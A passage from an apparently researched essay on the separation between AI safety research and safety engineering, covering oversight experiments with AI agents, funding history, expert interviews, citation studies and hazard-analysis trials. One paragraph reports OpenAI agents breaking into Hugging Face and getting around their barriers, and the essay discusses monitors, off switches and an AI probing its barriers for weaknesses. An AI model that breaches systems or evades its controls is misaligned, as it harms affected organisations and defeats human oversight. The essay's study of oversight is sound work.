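A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent error came right after a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

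The study also supports the NTSB's doubts about using hands on the wheel as a measure of attention. People who found the errors spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. A system like Uber's new camera can detect that an operator has looked away, but not whether someone looking at the screen understands what is on it.

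Half the programs that passed the checks were wrong, probably a much higher rate than most users of such agents encounter. If rarer errors are harder to notice, people may do worse at work than in this laboratory. But a professional with customers to protect may check more carefully than a volunteer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

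In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem with a better display. Their agent answered questions by browsing the web, and the existing display listed every step it took. The new one also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays and judged whether the agent's answers were right.

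They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. When they caught a wrong answer, the new display cut the average time from 271 to 230 seconds. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. One possible reason is that the green ticks beside requirements reflected the agent's own reasoning, so the display also showed a tick when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

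*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's finished work will not reliably catch its errors, so people need to supervise agents while they run. Someone could then stop a harmful action before it happens. Office workers would also be in the same position as the driver near Williston, watching a system that usually works well and waiting for it to fail.

### Supervising a more capable system

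Bostrom and Muehlhauser could reply that all this concerns the wrong problem. They expected a machine much more intelligent than its supervisors, and a clearer display does not help someone who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. Bainbridge had raised the same difficulty in 1983, and later human factors researchers acknowledge it. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues write that one of the risks of an AGI combat aircraft is that it becomes superintelligent and people can no longer manage it.

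Some of the evidence supports the reply. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the pattern suggests that supervisors need to understand the work. People who often delegated tasks to AI agents did no better than others, so practice at delegating did not make up for a lack of programming skill. In earlier interviews for the same study, one person said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills "rusty", and if this is common, delegation weakens the skill that supervision requires.

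However, the advanced programmers still missed 43 per cent of the errors, in short programs that they could presumably understand. The web-browsing agent was no more capable than its supervisors either, since many of them checked its answers by doing the task themselves. The failure of its new display shows that supervision is difficult even when people can do the task themselves. In Williston and Tempe, a person looking at the road could have seen what the machine had missed or misidentified. A safety programme that prepared only for superintelligence would not have prevented those deaths.

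The reply also treats human factors as the design of displays, but much of what the NTSB recommended or approved in its Tempe investigation had nothing to do with displays. One example is Volvo's emergency brake, which Volvo's simulations suggested might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When British testers repeated the crossing with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably. The brake was much simpler than Uber's software and could work without analyzing it, because it only had to detect something in the road. Similarly, people may be able to limit what a more capable AI can reach, or refuse to run its programs without a proof that a simple checker can verify.

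This approach has a limit because an AI might study its barriers for weaknesses, which a pedestrian does not do with the brake. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 found ways around their barriers, which supports Bostrom's argument. But OpenAI's staff also saw early signs of trouble and failed to recognise them, the kind of failure that human factors researchers study.

The reply is therefore a good reason not to rely on human supervision as the last defence against a superintelligence, but it does not justify leaving human factors out of research on off switches. An AI that never resists its off switch is still dangerous if nobody notices that the switch needs to be used.

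## Grants, conferences and meetings

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the work on risks from superintelligence, and together they spent $1.75 million. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that total spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The estimates were meant partly to help the community find its blind spots, but they left out research on verification and control done outside the community, because the relevance of that research was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to find. A donor using the estimates to look for gaps would therefore not have seen any work in safety engineering.

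### Who paid for the early work

The early money came largely from individuals who shared the community's concerns. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky led, names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a major donor to MIRI. As late as 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI received several donations from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency. Donors like these mostly let a charity choose its own problems, whereas NASA gives a contractor a specific aircraft and a list of outcomes to prevent.

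Donors gave larger sums in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks, which Tallinn paid for. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to AI research involving fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. About 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total, and the institute chose 37 projects.

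The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the amount recommended for each project. The amounts add up to $6.7 million, although the institute elsewhere gave totals of $6.5 million and $7.1 million. Sorted by title and abstract, with each grant counted once, they look like this:

| Subject | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Giving machines the right goals, values or ethics | 12 | $2.01 million |
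| Strategy and forecasting, including $1.5 million for a centre under Bostrom | 4 | $1.69 million |
| Reliable, secure or explainable AI | 7 | $1.26 million |
| Economics, law, policy and professional ethics | 6 | $0.86 million |
| Meetings and education | 4 | $0.45 million |
| Formal verification | 3 | $0.34 million |
| Risk analysis | 1 | $0.10 million |

None of the 37 lead investigators was a safety engineer or human factors researcher by profession. Two came fairly close, and together they received less than 5 per cent of the money. André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, got $200,000 to extend a tool for proving things about machines that move, such as cars and aircraft. The tool had already helped to check the American collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but this took a good deal of effort, and he wanted to make such proofs easier for systems that contain AI. Baum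 got $100,000 to apply fault trees to the development of superintelligence. In his abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he promised to estimate how likely each step was. The fault tree that he and Barrett published in 2016 contained no such estimates.

Several other projects dealt with people. Manuela Veloso wanted robots to explain their choices so that people could correct them, Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, and Owain Evans wanted AI to learn people's preferences even when they procrastinate or plan poorly. But no abstract proposed to measure whether a person supervising a machine would notice that it had failed.

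The institute also gave almost $200,000, about as much as Platzer received, to two programmes that taught students to reason better. One was a workshop for promising AI students on the thinking skills and biases that its organisers considered most relevant to alignment. Ridgway, the retired safety engineer whom MIRI interviewed, had wanted similar training for his own profession.

### Whether the funders turned safety engineers away

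The list of winners does not show how many safety engineers applied. The institute's guide for applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, gave them some encouragement. It described the handover of control between an automated vehicle and its driver as a promising subject, and included the question of how to divide tasks between people and computers. Both are human factors topics, though the guide did not use that term. It also suggested that software engineering standards might prove a better way to gain confidence in large AI systems than formal verification.

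The funding terms were less encouraging. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme a year and a half later, it found that many projects had three-year grants averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. Some applicants had worried about who sat on the review panel. Amodei, a member, argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants. Eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and overlaps heavily with the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would probably have done similar work anyway.

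The funder had also become more worried about researchers who relabel their existing work as AI safety. This is a sensible worry when trying to start a new field, but a safety engineer who offered to apply an established method to AI could easily look like one of those researchers.

Open Philanthropy also got its advice from AI researchers before entering the field. It published notes of conversations with three senior computer scientists (Russell, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich), and Amodei and Steinhardt were its technical advisers. None of the experts it named worked in safety certification. Its 2015 review contrasted AI with bridges, which engineers can show to be safe because bridges have well-understood properties and a limited range of tasks. Steinhardt made a similar argument in an essay that year.

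### The sponsors of safety engineering

Safety engineers had their own sponsors, with at least as much money. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to find ways of showing that vehicles and other machines with parts that learn remain safe, using evidence that engineers can update while the machine is in service. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme began in 2018 with £12 million from the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity with roots in ship inspection. Over the five years originally planned, that is £2.4 million a year, well above the $1.75 million MIRI spent in 2016.

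The York programme produced guidance for people building systems. The University of York describes an online body of knowledge where developers could look up how to carry out an STPA on a robot that works beside people, or how to use simulation as evidence about a self-driving car. A related paper divided machine learning into stages, from collecting data to running the finished system, and set out what engineers should be able to show at each stage.

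Both programmes started after the 2015 grants, so they cannot have drawn safety engineers away from the Future of Life Institute's competition. But aerospace funding for adaptive software began much earlier. Diana Spears, whose work Yampolskiy and Fox had cited, gave a talk at NASA's Ames Research Center around 2000 on checking software agents that learn. Researchers there and Rushby at SRI quickly took up the subject. An engineer who wanted to work on the safety of learning machines could therefore have found a sponsor the year Yudkowsky founded his institute, even without knowing of him.

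### What each venue rewarded

Writers on Less Wrong earned points from readers who liked clear and original arguments. Mathematicians at MIRI's workshops worked on the institute's open problems. Machine-learning conferences accepted papers that presented a new algorithm or theorem, usually with tests that other researchers could repeat.

SAFECOMP, a European conference on computer system safety held since 1979, has a strong industrial side. A paper there might show that a method of analysis works on a railway signal or a medical pump. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association founded in 1991, caters even more to practitioners, who attend its events to learn what their peers do. An engineer can contribute something useful there without having discovered anything new.

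Work that built a career in one of these communities counted for little in the others. A hazard analysis of a single product would have interested few Less Wrong readers, and a machine-learning conference would not have accepted it. A theorem about an AI that nobody could build had no obvious use for a company seeking approval for a railway signal.

Yet the two groups' interests overlapped more than this suggests. Ridgway wrote for the club's newsletter about probability and bias, two subjects popular on Less Wrong, and the club asked him to give the after-dinner speech at its 2014 symposium. Muehlhauser linked to six of the newsletter articles when he interviewed Ridgway for MIRI.

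Machine-learning conferences were also open to safety engineering. In 2004 NIPS, one of the largest, held a workshop on verifying and testing systems that learn, and Dragos Margineantu of Boeing was one of the organisers. Dietterich spoke on the topic at NIPS in 2006, and in 2015 he and Margineantu ran another workshop, where participants discussed verification and the engineering of learning software. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists that workshop among the funded events.

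Dietterich is the best example of someone who moved between these fields. He advised Open Philanthropy, received $200,000 in the 2015 competition, and gave the overview talk at MIRI's workshop on transparency in May 2016. In a short 2018 paper, he argued that an organisation using AI in dangerous work needs the habits of the high-reliability organisations that Perrow's critics had studied.

MIRI's transparency workshop was about why people find it so hard to understand what an AI is doing, which is partly a question about people. Of the 20 participants, five worked at MIRI and three at Google, and most of the others came from universities or AI safety organisations. No participant's listed affiliation suggests work in human factors. MIRI's wider series of talks and workshops that summer drew over 50 people from 25 institutions, so MIRI could attract outsiders when it tried. Those it is known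 to have attracted were mainly AI researchers.

### MIRI's interviews with safety specialists

Muehlhauser interviewed dozens of outside experts in 2013 and 2014, several of whom knew a great deal about safety engineering. The two fields stayed apart despite these conversations, which suggests that lack of contact was not the only reason.

John Fox, who trained in experimental psychology, spent decades building AI for doctors. In *John Fox on AI safety*, Muehlhauser asked him whether safety had been straightforward to deal with in practice, and Fox said it had not. In the early 1990s he set up a project to design medical AI that could be trusted with dangerous decisions, and he assumed that suppliers would accept a duty of care, as drug makers must. He found that they cared about getting customers and that "safety always takes a back seat". He also feared that AI would erode the skills of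 the doctors who remained responsible for patients, as Bainbridge had feared for plant operators.

Fox thought that a hazard and operability study, a method ICI had developed for chemical plants, would probably be enough for a simple household robot. For a medical superintelligence, he saw no convincing reason to believe existing techniques would suffice, because its designers could not anticipate all the hazards it would meet. Fox, an expert in the older field, agreed with MIRI on this point. He also proposed an exchange, saying that he had much to learn from people who studied superintelligence and that experience in hospitals might ground their debates. Muehlhauser next asked what artificial intelligence might learn from natural intelligence, rather than how a hazard study works.

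He asked Spears much more about her methods. She had studied how to verify an agent's plan again after the agent learns something and changes it. Suppose the plan must always keep two robots a certain distance apart, and learning changes one destination. Checking the whole plan again may take too long for a machine in use, so Spears checked only the altered part and whatever depended on it. In her experiments this was up to half a billion times faster.

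Her problem resembles MIRI's question about an AI that rewrites itself, but it is far easier. The plan has a finite number of states, the safety rule is fixed, and a separate program does the checking. The agent never has to trust its own logic, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

Kathleen Fisher ran a DARPA programme called HACMS, which aimed to build vehicles and similar machines with provable safety and security. Muehlhauser asked her how anyone could verify a system that keeps learning. She described using a simple monitor that switches control to a basic system if the intelligent system is about to leave a safe range. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the basic system, but not the intelligent system. The emergency brake that Uber turned off in Tempe would have done a similar job.

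Muehlhauser also suggested to Fisher that work on verifiably safe systems is harder to divide among many people than ordinary development, because each step depends on earlier ones. She agreed. If this holds for advanced AI, hiring more researchers speeds up unsafe projects more than safe ones, which would have mattered to an institute that expected a race.

Ridgway got six questions, most of them about philosophy and psychology, the part of his work closest to MIRI's own interests. None mentioned AI. In his answers, he explained a principle of British safety law, under which some risks are intolerable and others are small enough to accept. Whoever is responsible for a risk between those limits must keep reducing it until further reduction would take disproportionate cost and effort. He pointed out that one party's precautions may increase another's risk, and that engineers had no agreed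 ethical rules for such cases.

Fox, Spears and Ridgway each wanted new institutions. Fox expected AI to need regulation like that of the drug industry. Spears told Muehlhauser that businesses rarely pay for safety without an incentive, and she proposed a certificate like those on electrical goods. She also wanted one of the US president's science advisers to study autonomous systems and to consult engineers from aerospace, transport and other industries where safety comes first. Ridgway wanted the law to require safety engineers in key jobs to belong to a professional body. Such advice was hard to apply to MIRI's technical agenda, published at the end of 2014, because the agenda was a list of mathematical problems.

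The interviews seem to have had some influence. MIRI's August 2014 post "Groundwork for AGI safety engineering" covered how to check adaptive software, Spears's speciality. The Future of Life Institute thanked Muehlhauser and MIRI in its guide for applicants, which described HACMS in the same words Muehlhauser had used when he questioned Fisher. The wording was probably DARPA's, so the match is weak evidence. Both examples concern formal methods, the part of safety engineering that MIRI already admired.

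### From the 2016 workshops to 2020

The two fields came close together for about a week in June 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared on 21 June. Two days later, with money from the 2015 grants, Steinhardt, Dietterich and researchers from MIRI, Stanford and Cambridge held a workshop on reliable machine learning at a large conference in New York. Participants discussed engineering practices, especially using a "red team" to try to corrupt a system's data, an idea familiar from computer security. The following week, the White House workshop at Carnegie Mellon brought Amodei and Mallah together with people who certify safety-critical systems.

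Workshop speakers called for hazard analyses of AI. But a workshop lasts a day or two, and nobody had to write a paper or share a grant with someone from the other field afterwards.

Regular meetings began in 2018, when SAFECOMP hosted the first international workshop on "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", nearly the name that Yampolskiy had proposed in 2011. Sister workshops followed in 2019, in January at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and in August at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Huáscar Espinoza, an engineer who worked on dependable systems, helped to organise all three. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, co-organised the two in 2019. The workshops gave researchers from both sides somewhere to publish together, though a workshop paper helps a career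 less than a main conference paper does.

The grants, conferences and meetings did not bring the fields together quickly. In August 2020 Ward still saw two separate communities. He cited a recent talk at Johns Hopkins University by Aryeh Englander, who had also called for more awareness and collaboration between them. Ward had worked in York's programme and was himself a link between the two.

His essay also contains an example of how easily the two groups could misunderstand each other. York's engineers used "assurance" for the whole process of setting safety requirements and gathering evidence that a system meets them. DeepMind's safety researchers, whose scheme Ward recommended as a step towards bringing the fields together, used the word for monitoring and controlling a running system.

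### Did separate money cause the gap?

Separate funding cannot explain how the gap began. Before 2015 the community had no large grant competition that could have excluded safety engineers. MIRI ran on modest donations, and its interests were well established by the time it had more money. When a large competition did open, its guide invited work on handover and engineering standards, but hardly any of the winners came from safety engineering. The simplest reading is that the funders drew on people they knew, who were already separate from that field. A list of rejected applicants could overturn this reading if it included many safety engineers.

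Money is a more plausible reason that the fields stayed apart. Baum had said that he lacked the funds to hire risk analysts, and one grant of $100,000 would not have paid for many. In 2016, a young researcher did not need to know what a safety case was to get a job at MIRI, DeepMind or OpenAI, or to have read Bostrom to build a career on safety cases at York.

Separate conferences and meetings explain less of the divide. Muehlhauser reached Fox, Spears, Fisher and Ridgway just by asking, and they answered at length. MIRI used some of what they said about verification but apparently little of the rest. It chose what to follow up based on what it thought the problem was, and a shared conference would not have changed that by itself.

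Shared funding came late. Russell had some early influence on public funders. After the 2015 open letter, an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, contacted him, and he argued for including language like the Future of Life Institute's in a call for proposals. In 2023 the foundation, Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million.

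Parts of the programme's announcement resemble a safety engineer's request for a safety case. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for the whole system and provide rigorous evidence, either from analysis backed by experiments or from mathematical proof. They also had to look for ways to monitor a system in use and to cope with "unknown unknowns", the subject of Dietterich's 2015 grant. A funder from the AI safety community helped pay for the programme.

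The programme is an imperfect test of what shared funding can achieve, because by 2023 companies were selling powerful AI and interest in its safety had grown widely. Its scope was also narrower than that of safety science. The summary for applicants covered test data, operating conditions and the inner workings of models, but did not mention the people who would operate the systems or the organisations they would work for.

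## Citation networks and interview studies

Since 2025, researchers have counted how often people who work on AI safety collaborate with those in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance by existing systems. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI safety and either safety engineering or human factors. The two large studies of safety and ethics are therefore only indirect evidence about the older disciplines. They also mostly cover papers published after 2016, when the early period was over.

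### How 83.1 per cent was computed

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "facial recognition" for ethics, and that a language model judged to be mainly about AI safety or AI ethics.

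Each paper's score was the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. About 45 per cent of papers were purely safety, 46 per cent purely ethics and the rest mixed. Roytburg and Miller gave each author a score based on all their papers, then linked every pair of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links joined two authors in the same field.

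Half of the remaining 4,564 authors had mixed scores, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent stayed within safety, and 68.2 per cent of those involving an ethics author stayed within ethics. If every author belonged to one field or the other, then for every 100 links within safety there would be about 77 within ethics and 36 between the fields. In that case 177 of 213 links, or 83.1 per cent, would be within a field. This matches the reported figure without a mixed category, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a field. They probably assigned them, because there are links between the fields, and an author with only pure safety papers cannot have written a paper with an author who has only pure ethics papers.

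The method itself also makes a high figure likely. A joint paper counts towards the scores of everyone who wrote it, so two people who always write together will be assigned to the same field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the authors' labels or rewired the links at random. Both procedures break the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so neither comparison can measure how much of the 83.1 per cent is due to that connection.

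Two of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker evidence of a divide than they suggest. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 53 per cent with the field labels shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics author could reach each other within five links, but the figure was even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15 per cent.

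### How 95.4 per cent was computed

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of papers instead of who wrote them. Its sample included 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review and from the publications of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers.

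A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the tensions between the fields and one for how well it integrated their concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed a paper as "disengaged" if both scores were below 3. This applied to 95.4 per cent of the papers, all but 163.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on making image recognition more accurate could count as disengaged simply because the tensions fall outside its subject. Of the safety papers, 40 per cent mentioned ethics, and 25 per cent of the ethics papers mentioned safety, usually in passing. They give no comparable figure for other pairs of neighbouring fields, so 95.4 per cent might be normal for specialised research.

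The researchers checked the model's scores on 272 papers, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own judgement if they found the reasons persuasive, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent check, because the researchers had seen the model's reasons.

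A paper's distance from ethics is a poor measure of its distance from engineering. In the detailed results, none of the 59 papers that scored high on both counts dealt with robustness or resistance to attack, compared with 20 per cent of the disengaged papers. Papers that connected safety with ethics mostly did so through questions about values and governance. A paper on keeping a robot within safe limits could be close to control engineering and still count as disengaged.

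### The missing count

Some researchers on the ethics side also used ideas from system safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2023 proposal by Weidinger and colleagues that did this and treated AI ethics and AI safety as parts of one discipline of safety engineering. A paper that used Leveson's methods to study discrimination would probably count as ethics in both network studies.

Roytburg and Miller's method would also miss much of the older field. Their published safety keywords include "formal verification" and "fail-safe", but not "hazard analysis", "safety case" or "human factors". They told their language model to reject papers that merely applied AI to another domain or discussed traditional software engineering. This filter would have rejected many hazard analyses of self-driving cars, and most would have appeared at other conferences.

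The closest thing to a direct count comes from *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an engineering review that searched for papers mentioning STPA, or the accident model behind it, together with machine learning, autonomous robots or similar systems. It found 144 papers, but 85 of them mentioned STPA only in the introduction, related work or future work. Removing duplicates and papers that did not really combine the two subjects left 31. The review looked for engineers' work on machines that learn, so its count does not show whether the AI safety community read any of that work.

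Other researchers have mapped the fields one at a time. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research activity had grown significantly since 2015. Okine, Zarei and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of human factors research in aviation safety*, did a similar analysis for human factors in aviation. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* lists engineering as one of the three main disciplines behind AI safety research, but that category does not separate safety engineering from other kinds of engineering.

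A direct measure would need five steps:

1. Collect the AI safety community's papers and forum posts for each year from 2000, treating links in the posts as references.
2. List the main journals, conferences and books of safety science and human factors.
3. Calculate what share of the community's references go to works on that list, and what share of the older fields' references go to the community.
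4. Do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers from the same years.
5. Read a sample of the citing passages to separate real use from passing mentions.

The fourth step matters most. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of the community's 40,000 references go to safety science, compared with 60 of 60,000 in ordinary machine learning. The community would be citing safety science half as often as its peers. Equal rates would mean that machine learning as a whole neglected safety science. The yearly figures would also show whether the fields grew closer after 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has 170 references, none of them to accident research, but it would be only one paper in such a count.

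### How the choice of papers decides the answer

A year before their study of the divide, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh described AI safety as a broad field that naturally extends older work on the safety of technology. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, they searched two databases in November 2023 for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references to and from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them.

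The search term "robust" brought in many ordinary machine learning papers. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a program when some of its data is mislabeled. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared this work to reliability engineering, and compared research on keeping agents within set limits to control theory. They based these comparisons on similar subject matter and did not count how often the papers cited engineers. The comparison with reliability engineering is also weak evidence of a link to system safety, because Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety.

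The review excluded papers whose contribution applied to only one use of AI. This was reasonable for a review of general methods, but most hazard analyses concern one system in one setting. The review therefore left out much of what safety engineers write, even though it found roots in engineering. It also excluded web forums.

The same 383 papers, first used as evidence of a field with roots in engineering, later became part of the 2026 study's safety collection, which mostly ignored ethics. Both descriptions can be true, since one concerns ties to engineering and the other concerns ties to ethics.

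Surveys that select papers more narrowly describe a narrower field. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a survey by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters in the alignment literature: agents, other AI systems, theoretical foundations, governance and human values. Safety engineering was not one of them. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns that the term "AI safety" has no clear boundary. CSET's analysts chose three topics and searched for those.

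### Forums, careers, forecasts and prizes

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. According to CITP, the Princeton research centre where they worked, they analysed four parts of the community's culture: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

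"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" describes how online forums, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions each supply people or ideas to the others. Its example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums that debate the future of AI. The student decides to work on the risks, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted on the same forums. Such a person can use forecasts to judge which dangers are urgent, and can win prizes for work on questions the community already considers important.

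This account fits Muehlhauser's path from reader of Less Wrong to head of MIRI, but other professions, including safety engineering, also have their own training, meetings and awards. To explain why accident research in particular stayed outside the community, someone would have to find members who proposed it and see how the others responded. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and chose not to examine parallel ones in depth.

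When somebody posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on a forum popular with the community, the only substantive reply complained that the main point was hard to find. Frazier (2024), a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, engaged with the paper more in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. He quoted it on the community's influence but thought the community's range of countries and professions made it hard to dismiss as insular. However, he defined the community very loosely, counting people who had raised similar concerns without calling themselves members. People in different professions can also read the same few websites, so a range of professions does not rule out insularity.

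### How insiders explain the insularity

Several people in the field accept that it is insular and give practical reasons. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, compared with three years in other fields. Alex Altair, who had recently been hiring for a research team, found it much easier to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy and did not want to.

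Academics had also kept their distance. Krueger says that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Transformer's criticism is more notable because it is close to the community, with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its main funder. But its reporter spoke mainly to AI researchers and did not raise the absence of safety engineers.

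In the article, researchers in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models often reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic conferences. A safety engineer could easily have made the same complaint. Lack of time is a good reason to avoid slow journals, but a weaker one for not reading James Reason's 1990 book on human error. It also cannot explain the separation from safety science in the early years, when MIRI expected advanced AI to be decades away and had time to study the foundations of logic.

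In both the network studies and these accounts, people often stay apart even when their subjects overlap. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, which fits Ahmed and colleagues' account. But the two kinds of study cover different people. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, so a researcher who writes only on the Alignment Forum would be missing from both counts, though typical of the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The word "insular" is also used differently, since in the counts it means separated from ethics researchers and in much of the reporting it means separated from university computer science.

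### Why technical researchers seldom study people

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on anything close to human factors. The study surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research that collects data from people. It recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together.

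Participants rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. Some methods involved people, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated test. For serious, current risks, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. If these effects add up, a technical researcher considering a serious future risk would rate the methods involving people only 0.09 points higher.

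Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. They were more often held back because they were unsure how to do research with people, but participants overall rated time and money as the biggest barriers. One researcher lost a grant and had to give up a roughly $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000. Status also mattered to some. One theorist avoided studies of people partly for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

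Cost and unfamiliarity would help explain why the researchers who designed off switches in 2016 represented the supervisor with a formula. But Bo and colleagues asked about the present, and their interviewees were probably more interested in studying people than most of the field. Bo and colleagues also counted any interview, survey or experiment, whether or not it involved operating a machine, so a researcher could run many such studies without reading Bainbridge.

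## Trials of safety-engineering methods on AI systems

If safety-engineering methods do not work on AI, researchers lost little by ignoring them. Several groups have tried hazard analysis, probabilistic risk assessment and safety cases on AI systems, from an infection alarm for premature babies to "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Large parts of these methods worked without changes. The parts that failed assumed, for example, that a system has a fixed purpose or known components, as a pump or a railway signal does.

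### An image generator

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried STPA and an older method on software that turns written descriptions into images. They followed both methods as published, without adapting them to AI. To learn how people build and use such software, they interviewed eight developers and evaluators and held workshops with 15 artists. They then analysed three stages, the first of which was filtering a large collection of captioned images to make a training set. The STPA of that stage went as follows:

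1. They listed six losses that artists and developers wanted to avoid, including loss of creativity, quality and reputation. They then named three hazards: a training set with poorly matched or low-quality images and captions, one with harmful content, and one with too little diversity.
2. They drew a diagram of who controls what. A responsible-AI team sets requirements for a product team, which designs the automatic filters that select the data.
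3. They took four control actions from the diagram and listed 22 ways in which these could be unsafe. For example, the responsible-AI team might send its requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters, which could lead to all three hazards.
4. They looked for causes. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) return to this case in *From Silos to Systems* and suggest one: the responsible-AI analyst may not have time to review the data before the product's launch.

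The older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), dates from the 1940s. The analyst lists the ways each step of a process can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores. For example, a hypothetical failure scored 8, 3 and 5 gets 120, while one scored 6, 7 and 6 gets 252 and takes priority even though it is less severe.

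The FMEA of the filtering stage also produced 22 entries. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished product might serve artists from those groups badly. Only the STPA revealed the problem of late requirements, because its diagram included the teams as well as the filters.

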